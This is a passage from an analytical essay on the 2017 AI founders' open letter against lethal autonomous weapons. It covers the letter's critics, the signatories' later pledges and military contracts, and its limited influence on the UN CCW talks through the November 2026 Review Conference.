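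Article 36 replied that Britain had never explained how existing law applied to these weapons or how much human control it required. Weapons reviews do not solve this, because each government judges its own weapons by its own reading of the law. If a state thinks a commander satisfies the law by choosing an area and a time, its lawyers can approve a weapon that another state's lawyers would reject. Gariepy's worry about tracing the person responsible also applies, because the law can punish an unlawful attack only if someone can show who ordered it.

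The objection also does not address much of what the founders feared. Humanitarian law governs how armies fight, but it does not limit how many weapons they buy, stop an arms race or slow a battle that has become too fast for people to follow. Someone can reasonably say that existing law is enough only if they think those dangers are exaggerated.

James Harland, a computer scientist in Melbourne, supported the letter in 2017 because he saw a chance to establish a legal framework before the technology arrived. If the Ukrainian account is accurate, that chance has gone. Some proposals now set different rules for weapons depending on what they target. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a contributor's post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. Such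 a treaty would let states keep their missile defences, so it would avoid one of the objections to a general ban.

### Too vague to act on

The founders described the weapons as a Pandora's box, and Scharre wondered why, if the danger was so great, they had issued a "mushy call to action" that left the solution open. One defence is that the Dutch cabinet approved of the letter because it did not prescribe a remedy. Scharre still thought the letter would be worthwhile if it sped up the talks.

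However, the Dutch reply supports the objection more than it supports the defence, because the cabinet could agree with the founders without changing its policy. It would probably have refused a moratorium, but the founders could then have argued against its position. FLI and Walsh were more specific in a pledge they launched in July 2018, in which the signatories asked governments for strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons.

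### What the signatories did next

The 2017 letter bound nobody, so signing it was weak evidence of how a founder would behave when offered a military contract. Signatories of the 2018 pledge went further, promising not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Max Tegmark of FLI presented the pledge at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm, and De Ingenieur reported that more than 2,400 individuals and 160 companies and organisations had signed it. The signatories included Musk, Bengio, Russell and Google DeepMind.

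In June 2018, Google made a broader promise not to design AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Suleyman had left the company by then, but Hassabis still ran DeepMind and co-wrote the blog post explaining the new principles. The change did not cancel DeepMind's separate pledge, which covered only lethal autonomous weapons.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Musk helped found OpenAI but left its board in 2018, so only the xAI contract reflects on him. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which used documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes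 ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that under these terms engineers were helping to build systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". This work contrasts sharply with the founders' alarm in 2017 about the misuse of their technology. It does not prove that anyone broke the pledge, because software that helps an officer choose a target is not a lethal autonomous weapon as long as the officer decides.

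At the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weaponry, and chose Musk as one of its leaders, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk to Co-Lead US Project on Future of Warfare* (2026). Musk was to work with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House. They had 120 days, according to Stanciuc's *Project Meridian* (2026), so their conclusions were due around the end of January 2027.

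Critics focused on financial conflicts of interest. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, pointed out that SpaceX and Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations on future autonomous weapons. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, also thought Hegseth was inviting such conflicts. Musk had also signed the 2015 and 2017 appeals, and in 2018 he promised not to support the development of these weapons. He could in principle use the study to argue for limits on them, but he will have broken his promise if he recommends that the United States build them.

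Other signatories behaved more consistently. Bengio, Russell and Clearpath, Gariepy's company, all signed the pledge, and Russell continued to warn about small drones. But all three founders had reasons to oppose these weapons apart from the letter, and Gariepy and Russell had campaigned against them before 2017. Signing the letter therefore probably had little effect on what they did later.

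## Did the letter change the UN talks?

The letter would have had an effect if a delegation cited it in Geneva, a state changed its position because of it, it led to a stronger mandate for the GGE, or it kept states from cancelling a session. It did not cause the creation of the GGE or the scheduling of the group's November 2017 session, because states had agreed on both in December 2016.

The November session was less certain to go ahead. On 30 August, Wareham was still telling diplomats that nobody had made progress on the unpaid dues. Brazil, the largest debtor, paid around September, and Wareham (2018) wrote in *Report on Activities* that this enabled the GGE to meet. The founders had complained about the unpaid dues only weeks earlier, so they may have added to the pressure. But they did not name Brazil, campaigners had been writing to its government since April, and Wareham mentions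 only the campaign's own appeals. Brazil's payment is probably the best evidence that the letter had a practical effect, but the only link between them is timing.

### Who cited the letter

Campaigners used the letter most in the days after its launch. On 30 August, Wareham delivered the *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Germany's Informal Event*, in which she quoted from most of the letter, pointed out that the founders had addressed the CCW specifically, and urged the diplomats to heed "this latest call to action".

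In November, Wareham told the GGE in her *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, CCW meeting* that thousands of AI and robotics experts wanted a treaty. She mentioned a short film released that week, but not the founders. A Human Rights Watch speaker at the same session did mention them. He first brought up the researchers' 2015 letter, then said that more than a hundred founders had issued one "consistent with the call for a ban", which was more accurate than the press release. His main message was that the CCW was failing, and he used both letters to argue that the people who understood the technology wanted faster action.

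No state appears to have cited the letter in Geneva. Wareham collected extracts from the speeches of 34 states at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2017, two months after the launch. The Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States regretted the missed meetings, as the founders had, but none of the extracts mentions the founders. Her detailed account of the November session does not record a delegation citing them either. She could have missed a passing reference, but she had recommended the letter to diplomats in August and had good reason to report any use of it. The clearest official response is the Dutch cabinet's reply, which went to its own parliament.

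The founders had also offered technical advice, and some of them gave it. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six speakers on the technology panel that opened the expert discussions. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, had signed the letter, and a third, Sean Legassick, worked for DeepMind, whose co-founder Suleyman had signed it.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings* (Evans, 2018) reports that Marcus explained that AI systems could not yet cope with anomalous situations or apply common sense. Legassick went further than the letter by telling the delegates that DeepMind as an institution supported a ban, months before the company signed the 2018 pledge. Two experts also said that, with industry's cooperation, inspectors could verify a ban much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention.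 This contradicts Gariepy's view that outsiders would have nothing to audit.

None of the accounts of the session connects the panel invitations to the founders' offer. Russell and Marcus appeared as professors, Russell had campaigned on the subject for years, and states had been inviting outside specialists since the first informal meeting in 2014, so the two might have been invited without the letter. The rules also restricted what a company could contribute, because only states may submit working papers to the CCW.

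### A film and two letters to prime ministers

On 6 November 2017, a week before the session, AI researchers in Australia and Canada published letters to their prime ministers, Malcolm Turnbull and Justin Trudeau. Walsh organised the Australian one. Five academics wrote the Canadian one, including Bengio and Hinton, who had both signed the founders' letter. Each group asked its government to become the twentieth to support a ban.

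In a newsletter issue for delegates that also carried Wareham's *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada explained why this mattered. He wrote that these were the first such letters addressed to national leaders. He thought they also showed that people whose careers depended on AI did not fear that a ban would harm its civilian uses.

The Canadian letter echoes the founders' letter more directly than anything else written that autumn. It warns of conflict "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", which matches the founders' wording exactly, and its offer of expertise to the government is worded similarly. So the August letter had some influence on how other researchers made their case, although they were addressing Ottawa rather than the CCW.

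Brazil became the twentieth state to call for a ban. Australia and Canada did not do what the researchers asked, and neither was on the campaign's list the following February.

The film that Wareham mentioned was *Slaughterbots*, a fictional video of nearly eight minutes in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill people. FLI produced it, and Russell showed it at a lunchtime event for delegates on 13 November. Walsh, a member of the campaign's delegation in Geneva, introduced the event and drew attention to the Australian and Canadian letters. Wareham does not say that he brought up the founders' letter, which he had organised less than three months earlier.

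The campaign found at least 369 articles about the November meetings. Wareham said serious press interest began with the two national letters, and she thought the film was "central" to the coverage that followed. She gave the founders no credit for this attention. The same few people were behind all of these efforts, so the effects of each are hard to separate completely, but by November the film and the newer letters had replaced the founders' letter as the campaign's main publicity.

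Publicity is weak evidence of diplomatic influence, though. Brazil and Iraq announced their support for a ban on the morning of 13 November, before Russell showed the film. The film was already online, but governments usually settle these positions well before a meeting starts.

### The November meetings

Eighty-six countries took part in the GGE's first session, from 13 to 17 November. The number of countries supporting a ban rose from 19 to 22, with Uganda joining on the last day. Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, called for negotiations on new international law. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the UK and the US opposed a ban. The British and American delegates said it was "too early" for one, and the Israelis stressed how futuristic the weapons were. France and Germany proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct,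 neither legally binding.

Nothing in Wareham's report suggests that any of the three new supporters acted because of the letter. All three were developing countries without a large AI industry, so it is not obvious why technology founders would have had special influence over them. The US and the UK, where the most signatories were based, did not change their positions.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the states agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any future autonomous ones, and that states remain responsible for the new weapons they deploy in war. They agreed that the GGE's work should not hamper civilian research or access to civilian technology. The group also wanted to examine how people and machines interact in such weapons, and states' options for dealing with the dangers.

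The founders had not asked for the sentence about civilian research, but it suited them because their companies mostly sold to civilians. States with large technology industries had their own reasons to want it, and a government that opposed a treaty could also use it to argue against regulation. Even the campaign had assured delegates that it did not want to stifle innovation, so everyone could easily accept the sentence.

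The parties met the following week, from 22 to 24 November. They kept the GGE's terms essentially the same and, according to the United Nations, gave it ten days in 2018. That was no more than states had originally planned for 2017. Human Rights Watch and the campaign had asked for at least four weeks. Human Rights Watch also wanted a mandate to negotiate by the end of 2018 and a finished protocol by the end of 2019. Gill, the chair, told delegates who complained about the lack of ambition that he shared their disappointment from a national perspective.

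The parties did deal with the founders' most specific complaint. Under new financial rules, if the full budget for a meeting had not been received 90 days beforehand, the chair could, with the parties' approval, make the meeting cheaper instead of cancelling it, for example by shortening it, holding informal sessions or cutting interpretation. The UN would also publish monthly reports showing who had paid. These changes might have saved the August session. However, states had commissioned the work on them at the December 2016 conference, so it was already under way when the founders wrote their letter.

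### From guiding principles to deadlock

The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) sets out ten "possible guiding principles". Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States developing these weapons should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and nobody should describe the machines as if they were human.

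The GGE also recorded concerns about arms races and about states going to war more easily. Much of this resembles the founders' warnings, but the resemblance isn't good evidence of their influence. Pakistan had raised terrorists, proliferation and a lower threshold for war in October 2017 without mentioning the letter, and the 2015 signatories had already made most of the same points. FLI attended the 2018 talks, so delegates could also hear these arguments from it directly. The GGE did thank experts from industry and the technology community, and it encouraged states to include more specialists in their delegations.

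The states were as divided as before on what to do next. Some wanted a legally binding instrument, others wanted a political declaration or practical measures for applying existing law, and some thought no new legal measures were necessary. In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines. The parties endorsed the full list that November, but the principles did not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

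Supporters of a treaty hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would agree to start negotiations. Russia, the United States and India were among the states that resisted, and the conference gave the GGE only ten more days of discussion. Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted another, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, and set up consultations in New York. The resolutions do not bind states, but the votes showed that few governments openly opposed dealing with the subject.

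The CCW also made a little progress. In November 2023 its parties asked the GGE to formulate the elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, and to report to the next Review Conference in 2026.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty went into that conference with the backing of many states. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, which suggests it had become more opposed to negotiations.

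The resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", so the 163 states that voted for it did not necessarily want a ban, or even a binding treaty. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published a narrower count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In 2017, only 22 states had supported a ban. The two figures measure different things, since a binding instrument could regulate some weapons and prohibit others, but support for new law had clearly grown a great deal.

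States disagreed mostly about the mandate. Brazil, whose debts had held up the 2017 talks, joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates stronger law, reported that the US and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

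The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the GGE two years to "elaborate" an international instrument. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states could regulate.

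The text leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, said Russian opposition had weakened the outcome. It quoted a diplomat who thought a protocol was "at least" still possible, despite the many obstacles the military powers had put in its way.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Max Tegmark of FLI complained that states were content to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". Both reactions are reasonable. In 2016 the GGE could only explore options, and now it has a deadline to develop an instrument. But that change took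 ten years, and the states most likely to use these weapons have still not agreed to any limits.

### What outside pressure can do under consensus

The CCW decides by consensus, so one determined government can block a proposal however many others support it. A public letter therefore helps only if it reaches the governments that are willing to block. The founders were fairly well placed to reach them, because many worked in the United States and the UK, but they wrote to all the parties at once. The Australian and Canadian researchers each wrote to one government, which could change its own position without anyone else's consent, but they failed too.

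Pressure can still make blocking embarrassing. A state that is nearly alone may let a weaker text through, as Russia did when the GGE was created in 2016. Something similar probably happened in 2026, when the reluctant states accepted a two-year process once the others had dropped the word "negotiate". Outside pressure can help produce another mandate, but the most reluctant states have the final say over what it contains.

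Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes the successes of AI activists to a coherent shared culture and to the strong bargaining position of scarce, sought-after specialists. The founders' letter reflected some of that culture but made little use of that bargaining position. An employer has to listen when an engineer it needs refuses to work on a military project. The founders did not threaten to withhold anything from any government, and Russia in particular had little to lose by ignoring them.

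Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021) criticised the wider campaign in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*. Sauer had been part of the campaign's delegation in Geneva in November 2017. They argued that campaigners had relied too much on methods that worked against earlier weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Autonomy is a function that many weapons can have, so it is harder to define and stigmatise than a single recognisable device. They preferred rules requiring human control to a ban on a category of weapon. If they are right, more signatures on a general warning would not have helped much, because states also needed a workable rule to agree on, and the founders had not suggested one.

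Supporters could also take the issue outside the CCW. Hannon reminded delegates in 2017 that states had done this when the CCW failed to act decisively on landmines and cluster munitions, and had concluded strong treaties elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, which hosted the 2017 letter welcoming the CCW's decision to take up the issue, now wants to follow that example. Its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published the day the Review Conference ended, includes "We must take the issue elsewhere" in its headline. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty that other states negotiated on their own, but it would not bind them if they refused to join.
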